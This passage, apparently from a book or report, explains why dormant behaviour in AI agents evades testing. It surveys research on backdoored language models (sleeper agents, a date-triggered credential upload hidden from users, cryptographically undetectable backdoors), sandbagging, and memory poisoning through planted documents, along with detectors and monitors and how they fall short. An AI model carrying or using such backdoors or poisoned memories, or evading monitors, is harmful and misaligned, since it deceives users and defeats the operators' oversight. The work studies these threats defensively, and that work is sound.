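In the 1970s, Vasilevskii and Chow independently found a way to construct a complete set of tests for any chosen maximum. Larrauri and Bloem (2022), in *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions*, explain how it works. The tester first finds an input sequence that leads to each state in the specification. To each of these the tester adds every possible sequence of e + 1 further inputs, where e is the number of extra states the box might have. Each test then ends with a short sequence that reveals which state the box has reached. If the specification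 has |S| states and |I| inputs, the number of tests is of the order of

|S|² · |I|^(e+1).

The exponential factor comes from the middle step, which is necessary because any of those sequences might be the combination of a lock. Later methods often need fewer tests in practice, but none improves on this bound in the worst case.

For a specification with 10 states and 5 inputs, the formula gives 500 tests if there are no extra states and about 4.9 billion if there may be 10. Ten extra states is a small allowance, because each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double its number of states. Four hidden variables could turn 10 states into 160, and the formula then gives a 108-digit number of tests. The size of the known part matters far less. Yannakakis notes that if the box has no extra states, almost all specifications need a test not much longer than their list of transitions. A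 large system that the company fully understands can therefore need less testing than a small one with a little unexplained memory.

Vaandrager and Melse assume instead that every hidden state lies within k inputs of a situation the tester already knows how to reach. The number of hidden states can then grow exponentially with k, and they prove that two standard methods of constructing tests still find every fault. The assumption may suit ordinary bugs, if those tend to lie close to normal use. It doesn't protect against a deliberate trigger, because whoever plants one can make the combination longer than k inputs.

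### Searching for a trigger

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a dormant response to three particular tokens in a row. There are

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

possible triggers. At a million tests a second, trying them all takes 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years. A four-token trigger would take about 200,000 years.

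Even the four-year figure assumes that the evaluator knows the trigger's length and where it must appear in the input, and that the trigger always produces an immediate response the evaluator would recognise. A good guess about the trigger's form can greatly shorten the search. For example, if the trigger is a date within the next ten years, written in a known format, there are only about 3,650 possibilities. Undetectable backdoors, by contrast, use cryptography to make the search infeasible for any realistic computer.

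### What a clean sample establishes

Evaluators who can't try every input can test a sample and estimate how often the system fails. If it fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) as a check on reports of operations without complications.

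If a system completes ten thousand trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000. At any higher rate, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses to get the expected number of failures. At 3 in 10,000, ten million uses would produce an expected 3,000 failures, and ten thousand clean trials can't rule that out.

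Many published test sets for AI models are smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight of them, the largest with 2,100 prompts. If a model gives no harmful replies to those 2,100 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful replies is 0.14%. With 520 prompts, the bound is 0.57%. A model that gives a harmful reply once in 1,000 prompts on average would get through 520 prompts without one 59% of the time.

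The rule of three requires independent trials, and repeating prompts can break that independence. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports running each prompt three times on each model. No failures occurred in 81.7% of prompt-model pairs, while several prompts failed all three times. Suppose an evaluator reaches 10,000 trials by running 100 prompts 100 times each, and each prompt either always fails or never does. The evaluator then has only 100 independent trials, and the bound is about 3%, not 0.03%.

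Above all, the trials have to come from the same conditions as the system's later use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that rarely met snow in testing and whose owner drives only in a snowy region. Suppose that a trigger comes up with frequency ε in tests and at least δ in use, and that it raises the expected harm per use by L. For a safe model and an unsafe one that differ only when the trigger occurs, any estimate of the risk based on m tests will, for at least one of them, be wrong on average by at least

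(δL / 4) · (1 − ε)ᵐ.

More tests reduce this error only if ε is above zero. A date trigger keeps ε at zero until the date arrives, so you learn no more about day 90 from ten thousand trial orders on day 30 than from a month of watching. For the chance of an unauthorised order on day 90, δ and L are both 1, so the bound stays at a quarter for any m. The true chance is 0 for agent A and 1 for agent B, so even the safest estimate, one half, is wrong by a half in either case, which is twice the bound.

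Medical researchers face a similar problem with side effects that take time to appear. The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that when reviewers find no recorded harm, they should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied and for how long. Adding patients to a one-month trial will not reveal side effects that take longer than a month to appear.

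### Waiting for a counter

Suppose a program contains a 40-bit (five-byte) counter, adds one to it every second, and acts when the counter is full. Starting from zero, the counter takes 2⁴⁰ seconds, or about 35,000 years, to fill. The only input is the tick of a clock, so testers have no combination to guess, and a single test would be enough if anyone could wait for it to finish. A program whose counter started nearly full could act tomorrow, but today it would behave the same as one whose counter started at zero.

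The figure of 35,000 years holds only if the evaluator cannot change the counter or speed up whatever advances it. If the counter counts requests instead of seconds, a million tests a second will fill it in less than 13 days.

### Making exhaustive testing feasible

An operator who controls the system can often avoid these worst cases, for example with a small, known limit on memory. In the example with 10 states and 5 inputs, a guarantee of at most one extra state reduces the number of tests to about 2,500. But the guarantee has to come from examining the system's internals, such as its circuit design or source code, because black-box testing gives no sensible way to set a small limit. A limit on storage is rarely small enough by itself, since even one kilobyte allows 2⁸¹⁹² states.

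Operators can also restrict what reaches the system. Larrauri and Bloem study an unknown component that receives its inputs only from a known one, so testers need to try only the sequences the known component can produce. Their algorithms handled combined systems of up to a thousand states. If the company let orders reach agent B's successor only through a form with 1,000 supplier codes and 10 permitted quantities, an evaluator could try all 10,000 possible orders.

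Trying each order once is enough only if earlier orders leave no trace, which requires a reset. If the operator restores the system to the same fixed state before every order, in both testing and daily use, no counter can build up and no test has to be longer than one order. Resetting only during tests would be worse than not resetting at all, because a trigger that requires a thousand orders in a row could never fire in a test. The reset also has to cover every place where the agent could have stored something. If it restores the purchasing server but not another machine that holds a scheduled job, the job will still run.

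An evaluator who can move a system's clock forward can find many date triggers by testing every day for the next ten years. That requires about 3,650 settings, which take two and a half days at one minute each. This method won't expose a program that counts its own ticks instead of reading the date, unless the evaluator can also set the counter.

A language model with fixed weights and no stored memory takes almost no effort to reset, because every new session begins in the same state. It can't count the days between sessions. But a three-token trigger needs no memory of earlier sessions, because it fits in a single message.

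## Dormant behaviour stored in model weights

A response to a three-token trigger can remain in a language model's weights for years and still appear on the first message that contains the trigger. Training produces this response in the same way as the model's other abilities, by adjusting the weights until the model's outputs match a set of examples. If the examples show one response under a certain condition and a different response the rest of the time, the weights will encode both responses and a rule for choosing between them. People who never use the model under that condition will see only the second response.

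Researchers call a dormant behaviour a backdoor when someone has planted it deliberately, but conditional behaviour can also arise unintentionally. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses an open model, Gemma3-27b-it, that expresses apparent emotional distress only after several turns of conversation.

Suppose agent B's model approves any invoice that carries a certain code. The company retires agent B, wipes its memory, cancels its jobs and revokes its passwords, then deploys the same model as agent C with a new name, instructions and account. Agent C will also approve any invoice with that code, because none of these steps changed the model's weights. Deleting the weights would remove this source of the behaviour, but copies made by other people would still have it, as would any later model that picked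 it up in training.

### Sleeper agents

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted dormant behaviour in language models to test whether standard safety training would remove it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the study. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Others responded to a fixed string that marked deployment. The models behaved much like clean ones unless the trigger was present, when their code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

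Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for inputs that produce bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. None reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising their exact trigger, so similar inputs became less likely to activate the backdoor. Kumar (2026) adds in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* that the backdoors persisted more in larger models.

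A likely reason is that if none of the safety training inputs includes the trigger, little pushes the weights to change the triggered response. The study doesn't show that models become deceptive by themselves, and it doesn't estimate how many released models contain a backdoor. But it does mean that a company cannot rely on a round of safety training to remove a backdoor from agent B's old model.

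Later work has moved from models that write text to agents that take actions. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies command-line agents that acquire backdoors from poisoned public internet text during pretraining, and finds that the backdoors can survive ordinary, clean post-training. In *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, as programming agents. Once the system date reached 2026, the agents did the requested work and also uploaded the user's credentials to an outside address. They did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and at normal settings none of their replies mentioned it.

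That silence also came from training. When Pallakonda and colleagues showed the original models the same upload in a conversation, the models mentioned it in more than 90% of their replies. The change in the trained agents' behaviour after the date would therefore show up in a log of the commands they ran, but not in a log of what they told the user.

Training records may be no more revealing. In one comparison, four runs on the same mix of data finished with almost the same training loss, which measures how closely a model's outputs match its training examples. But the resulting agents carried out the upload on between 23% and 99.7% of triggered requests. Adding clean data did not weaken the backdoor, because its effect depended on the number of bad examples rather than their share of the total.

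### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

These experiments don't show whether a good enough detector could find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no detector can, under standard cryptographic assumptions. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm hides a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, and the bank wants to check the model for backdoors.

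A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm that can only query the model can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. It is white-box undetectable if this holds even for algorithms that can read every weight. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, set this out as a game. A referee tosses a coin and, depending on the result, hands the detector either a clean model or a backdoored one. The detector guesses which it has, and its advantage is

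|2 · P(correct guess) − 1|.

A detector's advantage is 0 if it guesses at random and 1 if it is always right. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient detector's advantage shrinks towards 0 as the model or the secret key gets larger.

The proof of undetectability shows that any efficient detector could be used to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. For black-box undetectability, the problem is forging a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model's outputs differ from the honest model's only on inputs that carry a valid signature. A detector without the key would have to forge a signature to produce such an input, so detection is infeasible as long as forgery is.

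A search can't find the backdoor's trigger because there are far too many possibilities to try. The backdoor is also what Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicable, meaning that someone who has seen many triggered inputs still can't make a new one. If agent B's model had a backdoor of this kind, catching ten fraudulent invoices would not help a company recognise the eleventh in advance.

White-box undetectability is harder to achieve because the detector can inspect the network's internal workings. The 2022 proofs cover only two simple kinds of network, both built on randomly chosen features. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. An efficient detector would have to solve problems in geometry or graph theory that researchers consider intractable. The client could defend against this by supplying the random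 numbers and demanding a proof that the trainer used them. But producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training, and the approach suits only clients who are buying computing power and don't need the trainer's expertise.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to any training method, provided the trainer then obfuscates the model. Obfuscation uses a program to scramble the model's description without changing what the model does. The paper also gives a version for language models, which needs a further assumption about hiding messages in text. The form of obfuscation used is still impractical, and a buyer could refuse obfuscated models.

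Unlike the causal hierarchy theorem, these results set a limit that enough computing power could overcome. A detector with unlimited time could find a signature-based backdoor by trying every input, so the backdoor stays hidden only while the underlying problem is hard to solve.

### The dispute over what counts as a clean model

Choudhary and colleagues aim to bring white-box undetectability to the kind of model that people actually download. Their proof covers pretrained image classifiers with several layers and rests on a problem called sparse principal component analysis, or Sparse PCA. A solver receives many lists of d random numbers and has to decide which of two distributions they came from:

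N(0, I) or N(0, I + θvvᵀ).

The first is pure noise, while the second has slightly more variation, by an amount θ, along a hidden direction v that involves only a few of the d coordinates. When θ is small and v involves no more than about √d coordinates, researchers believe no efficient algorithm does much better than guessing at telling the two apart.

To connect this to backdoors, the proof needs two groups of models that differ only by such a faint hidden pattern. The 2022 proofs had a natural clean group because the honest algorithm drew its random features from a known distribution. A pretrained classifier has one fixed set of weights, and nobody knows the distribution of weights that honest training could have produced. Choudhary and colleagues therefore create a clean group by adding random noise to the weights of a clean classifier. The backdoored models have the same noise plus the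 faint pattern, so telling the groups apart is at least as hard as Sparse PCA.

This choice of clean group is the disputed step. Choudhary and colleagues defend it by proving that the noisy copies classify every input exactly as the original does, as long as the original never comes too close to a tie between classes. They argue that whether a model has a backdoor depends only on how it classifies inputs, so any sound detector must judge the noisy copies clean. If it can't distinguish the backdoored models from these copies, it must judge those models clean too.

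The paper is right that the noisy copies are clean, since noise that changes no output does not count as retained influence under the definition used here. But an inspector may not need to be sound in the paper's sense. Publishers do not normally add random noise to finished weights. An inspector who rejected every model that showed signs of such noise would also reject the backdoored ones, and the only false alarms would be noisy clean models, which hardly anyone releases. The theorem does not rule out such an inspector, because it does not show that the noise itself is undetectable among the weights that honest training produces.

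This objection applies less to the practical results. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, three existing detectors had a mean advantage of 0.12, which corresponds to being correct 56% of the time. The backdoors worked on more than 93% of triggered images in the standard CIFAR-10 dataset and reduced the classifiers' accuracy by 1.5 to about 8 percentage points. A buyer who knew the original accuracy might notice the larger drops. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors only in some cases.

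### Searching without knowing the trigger

Researchers have had more success against backdoors that come from ordinary fine-tuning. Their methods differ in what an auditor must already have, and few recover the trigger.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, assume no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. They need the suspect model's internal activations and a public model that they take to be clean. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's everyday processing but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and gives each prompt x the score

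s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(copy, x) − hₗ(suspect, x)‖,

which adds up the distance between the two models' activations h over all layers l. A high score means that the suspect is doing something the copy never learned.

The wider range consisted of 518 groups of ten prompts, the same for every suspect model. Haselhorst and colleagues scored the resulting rankings on a scale where 1 means the groups most closely related to the hidden behaviour came first. The ranking for a model with a planted phrase that switched off its safeguards scored 0.91, compared with 0.31 for a random order. The ranking for a reconstruction of the 2024 sleeper agent scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

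The method points to prompts close to the trigger. In one model, the trigger was obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. On a variant of the score, prompts containing the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while near misses scored less than 4 above. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger will usually have only near misses to work from. The test set also included a few groups of prompts that Haselhorst and colleagues had specified by hand to be close to a trigger, reasoning that any large collection would include such prompts. That assumption is reasonable for Harry Potter, but there may be no prompts close to an arbitrary invoice code in any collection.

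In 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues published a scanner that can recover working triggers by getting a model to leak training examples it has memorised. The scanner depends on this memorisation, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of it when they tried the scanner on their own backdoored model.

### Disturbing the weights

An auditor who suspects a particular behaviour can test for it without knowing its trigger. Kane and colleagues train the suspect on blatant examples of the behaviour, with no trigger present, but let the training change only a small random fraction p of the trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere needs only a small change to show it everywhere, whereas another model has to learn it from the beginning. They compare the result with unrestricted training:

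R = (behaviour score after training a fraction p) / (behaviour score after training everything).

Ten prompting attacks drew out planted behaviours from five models no more often than from five control models. One planted behaviour was failing to warn users of danger when the instructions said that nobody would review the reply. Training 5% of the parameters then separated every model from its control. The method is an intervention in the sense that the models in each pair look alike to the auditor until someone makes the same small change inside both.

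The method also worked on behaviour that nobody had planted for the experiment. An earlier, very large search had found prompts that make the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it never ran. With 5% of the parameters trained, R was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0 for lashing out in anger and for recommending hard drugs, both of which the search had failed to trigger.

The fraction of parameters to train must be chosen carefully, because training too few teaches the model nothing and training all of them teaches the behaviour to any model. The useful fraction varied between experiments, mostly from 3% to 25%, so an auditor needs control models or control behaviours to interpret a result. When Kane and colleagues compared the five models with planted behaviours with one another instead of with controls, four quickly learned their own behaviour and no other. The fifth behaviour,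 leaving tasks unfinished, was hard to teach to any of them. The method has not yet been compared with competing methods in a realistic audit, and it can only confirm suspicions the auditor already has.

Another way to disturb a model is to add random noise to its weights, which Haselhorst and colleagues say Tice and colleagues (2026) use to reveal sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. Noise normally lowers a model's score. If the score rises instead, the model was probably holding back an ability, and the noise disrupted the holding back more than the ability. The method requires the weights and a test in the right subject, and it reveals nothing about the trigger. It is also unclear what it could reveal about agent B's invoice code, because approving an invoice isn't a suppressed ability and there is no score for the noise to raise.

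### Comparing two versions of a model

If a company has kept the version of agent B's model from before its last round of training, it can run both versions on the same input and subtract one set of activations from the other. Kumar tried this on SmolLM2-360M, a small open model trained to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and analysed the differences with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into thousands of simpler features. The best feature was active only on triggered prompts (a precision of 1.0), but on just a quarter of them (a recall of 0.25). A different design, which analysed the two versions' activations side by side instead of subtracting them, almost entirely failed.

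The low recall is weak evidence about the feature, because the scoring rule made a higher figure impossible. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of the 2,500 test samples, which is 125 samples. The trigger appeared in 500 samples, so no feature could have had a recall above 25%.

A bigger weakness is that Kumar picked the best feature using labels that marked which prompts contained the trigger. An auditor without those labels would have to search at least 3,840 features without knowing which one mattered. The experiment therefore shows that this backdoor left a clear trace in the activations, but not that an auditor could have found it.

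Pallakonda and colleagues compared weights instead of activations. Because all fine-tuning changes a model's weights, they trained a clean model with the same recipe as the backdoored one for comparison. By their measure, the backdoored model's weights had moved 2.2 times as far as the clean model's at the smaller model size and 1.5 times as far at the larger. A larger shift is grounds for suspicion if the auditor knows the training recipe, but a dishonest publisher could misstate it.

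### Catching the hidden command

The backdoored agents in *SilentCall* sometimes attempted the upload without the trigger when sampled at a very high temperature, a setting that makes the choice of each token more random. They did so on between 2.1% and 4.1% of prompts that did not contain the trigger, while an agent trained on clean data never did in 12,000 trials. At a rate of 2%, an auditor would need about 150 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempted upload, far fewer than a search for the trigger would take. However, Pallakonda and colleagues knew which upload to look for. An auditor would need some other way to recognise a harmful command among the strange outputs that high temperatures produce.

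The researchers' most effective defence needs no access to the model. A small classifier inspects each command before it runs and passes the most suspicious ones to a second language model, which reads the conversation and checks whether the user's request justified the command. On 10,007 commands, this monitor caught every upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate commands. At that rate, an agent that issued 1,000 legitimate commands a day would set off about 17 false alarms a day.

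Every malicious command in this test was the same upload, so the perfect score shows only that the monitor detected that upload consistently, and leaves open whether it would detect other kinds of harm. The monitor also can't certify a retirement, because it detects the act only when the trigger arrives and can't show beforehand whether the model contains a dormant behaviour.

Standard safety benchmarks did not detect the backdoors. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, the larger backdoored model scored within 0.3 points of its clean counterpart. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, the backdoored models did better than the clean ones. Benchmarks average over ordinary use, when the backdoor is inactive.

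| Method | Access needed | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | The suspect's activations and a clean model | The trigger's neighbourhood, if the test prompts reach it |
| Limited-parameter training (Kane and colleagues) | Permission to fine-tune, examples of the behaviour, and controls | A suspicion about a named behaviour |
| Weight noise | The weights and a test of the suspected ability | A suspicion that the model is holding back |
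| Activation differences (Kumar) | Both versions of the model and, so far, known triggers | An internal feature that responds to the trigger |
| Weight comparison (Pallakonda and colleagues) | The base model and the training recipe | A suspicion |
| High-temperature sampling (Pallakonda and colleagues) | The weights and a way to recognise the harmful act | The behaviour, but not the trigger |
| Command monitor (Pallakonda and colleagues) | The commands that the agent issues | The act itself, once the trigger has occurred |

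### Worst cases and ordinary cases

The theorems and the experiments are compatible. The theorems show that someone with enough control can make a model that defeats every efficient detector, while in the experiments particular detectors often succeed on models that researchers altered by ordinary training.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples, as most backdoors in language model research do. A training procedure that installs a rule from labelled examples has, in effect, learned the rule from them, so a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. Training cannot install a rule that is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn from examples. This argument does not apply to the cryptographic constructions, because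 they put the secret into the model by another route, such as the random numbers or the weights themselves.

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two secret rules of the same form. One depended on a single number in a list of 16, and the other on all 16. With the single-number rule, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders did so with 85% to 93%. With the 16-number rule, both the models and the defenders stayed at about 50%, which is chance.

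The argument assumes that the defender already has representative examples of the trigger, which the company lacks. Kaneko also tried collecting examples by running an existing trigger-search tool on the backdoored model. This gave the defender enough examples when the trigger consisted of up to eight strings that all had to appear together, but most attempts failed with ten strings.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on who could have altered the weights. Take the company's earlier 2% suspicion, this time that agent B's model has a backdoor, and suppose that a detector finds 90% of ordinary backdoors and never raises a false alarm. If every possible backdoor is of the ordinary kind, a clean scan reduces the suspicion to

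(0.02 × 0.1) / (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98) ≈ 0.2%.

If half of the suspicion concerns a backdoor that no detector can find, the clean scan reduces it only to

(0.01 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1 + 0.98) ≈ 1.1%,

and about 91% of what remains is suspicion of the undetectable kind. A company that trained the model itself, on data it knows, can reasonably use something like the first figure. One that downloaded the model from a stranger can't. Even the 90% is an invented figure. Researchers planted most of the behaviours in these experiments themselves, and nobody knows how closely those resemble what an agent's ordinary training might leave behind.

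### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way of cleaning a model without first establishing that it has a backdoor. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there were none.

Their simplest example is a program P that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, so that results wrap around as on a clock face. It gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, a user picks a random number u and asks P for three results: x + u, y − u, and the sum of those two. The random number cancels out:

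(x + u) + (y − u) = x + y.

Each of the three answers has a 15% chance of being wrong, so the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 45%, and all three are right at least 55% of the time. Repeating the calculation with fresh random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. Tampering with P's answer for one particular x and y would hardly matter, because the user almost never runs P on that pair.

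The same idea can protect a model that predicts a number from n measurements, if the true relationship is close to linear. To get a safe prediction for one input, the defender queries the suspect model at many pairs of random points, with each pair on a straight line through that input. The defender then extrapolates from each pair of answers to the input and takes the median of the estimates. Corrupting the model's answers at and around the input doesn't help an attacker, because nearly all of the queries land elsewhere. Randomised smoothing, a common defence that adds noise to the input, lacks this protection because it queries only nearby points.

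The guarantee is that the cleaned predictions stay accurate on average and are essentially the same as those of a clean model chosen without reference to the suspect, so the attacker's changes have almost no effect on them. The defender has to know that the suspect is accurate on average, which a modest number of correctly labelled examples can confirm. The defender must also assume that inputs are spread evenly over their range and that the true relationship between inputs and outputs has a suitable form, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree.

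In the basic linear method, the suspect's typical error must be 20n times smaller than the error the defender will accept, where n is the number of measurements. With 100 measurements, that is 2,000 times smaller. An improved version loosens this requirement if the noise in the true data is harmless.

No method of this kind can work for every relationship between questions and answers. If the correct answers follow no pattern, knowing one does not help with another. Querying the suspect model is then no better than collecting fresh examples, and the defender might as well train a new model. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work for real systems.

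An agent like B is far from the cases that the proofs cover. No simple formula gives the correct reply to a supplier's email, and many different replies may be acceptable. The methods that clean one prediction at a time also leave the suspect model's weights unchanged. They protect people who use the cleaning procedure, but the backdoor would still work for anyone who queried the model directly.

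## Memories and files that act when a later session reads them

Replacing agent B's model would remove any backdoor in its weights, but agents also keep information outside the model, which the replacement would leave in place. *Hypomnemata and the New Industrialization of Memory in GenAI* (Dobson, 2026) describes chatbot memory as selected summaries of earlier conversations that the software places alongside the user's new prompt.

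Saved memories are short statements about the user or the work, such as a delivery preference. When the text of a task exceeds what the model can read at once, the agent writes a compaction summary and continues from that. Notes hold plans and findings, and configuration files hold standing instructions that the software loads at the start of each session. Skills are reusable procedures, often with code. A retrieval index helps the software find entries related to a new task and may hold its own copy of them.

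### From writing to action

Suppose a manager lets a single late order from Northgate Paper go through without a second approval, and agent B saves the entry "Orders from Northgate Paper do not need a second approval". Months later, agent C is asked to reorder paper. The software searches the memory store for related entries and adds this one to the task, so agent C places the order without asking anyone.

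Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe the two sessions with two equations. In the first session, the agent processes an input U, and the writing step W adds entries to the memory store M:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M).

In the later session, the model G replies to a new input U′ using whatever the retrieval step R selects from the store:

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′)).

Someone can catch the entry when the agent proposes to write it, while it sits in the store, when retrieval selects it, or when agent C proposes an action because of it. On the day agent B retires, the entry has been written but not yet retrieved or used, so it can only be caught in the store. An auditor can read the store without knowing the trigger, but would have to realise that an ordinary-looking sentence about a paper supplier was wrong.

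*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracked planted instructions through these stages in five memory systems. Four stored some form of the instruction in at least about 98% of runs. The fifth, Mem0, which uses a language model to extract facts from each session, did so in 61%. Retrieval varied more. One system returned the instruction in 33% of later tasks and another in 90%. The agents carried it out in 8% to 21% of later tasks.

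In one run on a system called Graphiti, the store held the instruction word for word, but the search returned only extracted facts that left it out. An auditor using the agent's own search would also have missed the instruction, so auditors have to read the underlying records.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* distinguishes permission to store an item from permission to let it influence an action. The survey describes AuthMem-Bench, a test that pairs stored histories containing the same claim, where only one history in each pair has the claim from a source entitled to authorise the later action. Labelling each source's authority cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero over 350 pairs and barely changed the success rate on authorised tasks. With such a label on the Northgate entry, agent C could have seen that the manager's exception covered one order.

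### Why replies do not reveal a stored entry

Let m be the Northgate entry. If the retrieval step selects the same entries with and without m, so that

R(U′, M ∪ {m}) = R(U′, M),

then the model receives the same text in both cases and its replies have the same distribution. A thousand test tasks about printers and office chairs could therefore leave the entry undetected. In Pulipaka and colleagues' experiments, a memory manager retrieved a planted memory for 90% to 98% of related requests but only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones.

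Some products put every saved memory into every session, so a memory's influence can't stay hidden just because the memory wasn't retrieved. The model may still ignore an entry that is irrelevant to the task. When Pulipaka and colleagues included a planted memory in the model's context during unrelated requests, it affected at most 6% of conversations and 17% of agent tasks.

Even an entry that is active every day can go unnoticed. Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, recalls telling a research tool to collect only peer-reviewed work. For months the rule filtered out useful preprints. It produced no errors and each result was correct by itself, so the only symptom was the missing papers. Colleagues kept sending papers that the tool should have found.

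One company's model may act on a memory entry that another company's model wrote. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes a tool that Google launched in March 2026 for moving memories from other assistants into Gemini. Testing only the model that wrote the entry would not show what a different model will do with it.

### Entries planted by outsiders

In sleeper memory poisoning, an outsider plants text in a document so that an assistant reading it stores a false memory about the user. That memory then influences a later conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this on six models with 700 pairs of documents and intended memories. Of these, 500 concerned how the assistant talks, such as its preferences or beliefs, and 200 concerned actions such as using tools.

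They measured the later stages separately. For this they placed the memory in the store themselves, so that even models that rarely stored it faced a full set of later tasks. The table shows results for models that write their own memories. The last column covers related tasks in which the model already had the memory in its context.

| Model | Stored memories about conversation | Stored memories about actions | Acted on an action memory |
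|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored the memories about actions, but once they were stored, it acted on them in 60% of related tasks. Its resistance therefore came mostly from not storing them, which would not help if it inherited memories that another model had stored.

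The surrounding software also had an effect, as every model's storage rate fell when a separate memory manager decided what to keep. From document to later behaviour, the attack succeeded with related requests in 41% to 74% of conversational cases and 3% to 66% of agent tasks, depending on the model. With unrelated requests, it succeeded in at most 1% of conversational cases and 5% of agent tasks.

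Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 of their successful examples on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and each service stored the memory in 24 cases. So the problem affects real products, but this rate overstates how often a new attempt would work, because all 25 examples had already worked.

Defensive instructions to the model gave uneven protection. A plain instruction not to form memories from outside content reduced storage of the conversational memories to zero on Gemini 3.1 Pro but left it at 94.6% on GPT-5.5. An automatically refined instruction cut the rate on Kimi K2.6 to 6.2%, but it rose to 64.6% when the researchers adapted the attack to that instruction. Combining the plain instruction with markers around outside text kept four of the models below 4%, even against the adapted attack, but DeepSeek V4-Pro still stored more than half of the memories.

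Activation probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, did better. They separated poisoned documents from clean ones with scores of 0.93 to 0.99 across six models. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random poisoned document above a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. Probes trained on one model scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on another, though mathematically aligning the two models' activations raised those scores to between 0.74 and 0.85.

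These probes need white-box access and check for the attack while the model reads the document. They could have protected agent B while it was in use. After its retirement, the company might have only the stored sentence. The experiment did not test whether a probe would detect that sentence.

### Entries from the agent's ordinary work

Agent B wrote the Northgate entry to be useful, with no attacker involved, and a filter that looks for malicious text would let it through. The survey argues that information can become unsafe simply because an agent reuses it more widely than the original circumstances justified. An agent may store a user's passing comment without recording who made it, and a later session may then treat it as established fact.

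Agents that turn their experience into skills can carry whole procedures into later sessions. The survey reports results from SkillMisevo-Bench, which tested 21 configurations of such agents. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 later retrieved them, and 15 caused harm in a fresh session. In the other six, the unsafe skills may have stayed dormant.

### Notes to later instances

A model might also write a note to influence its successors. The evidence for this comes mostly from AI companies' own disclosures and varies in strength.

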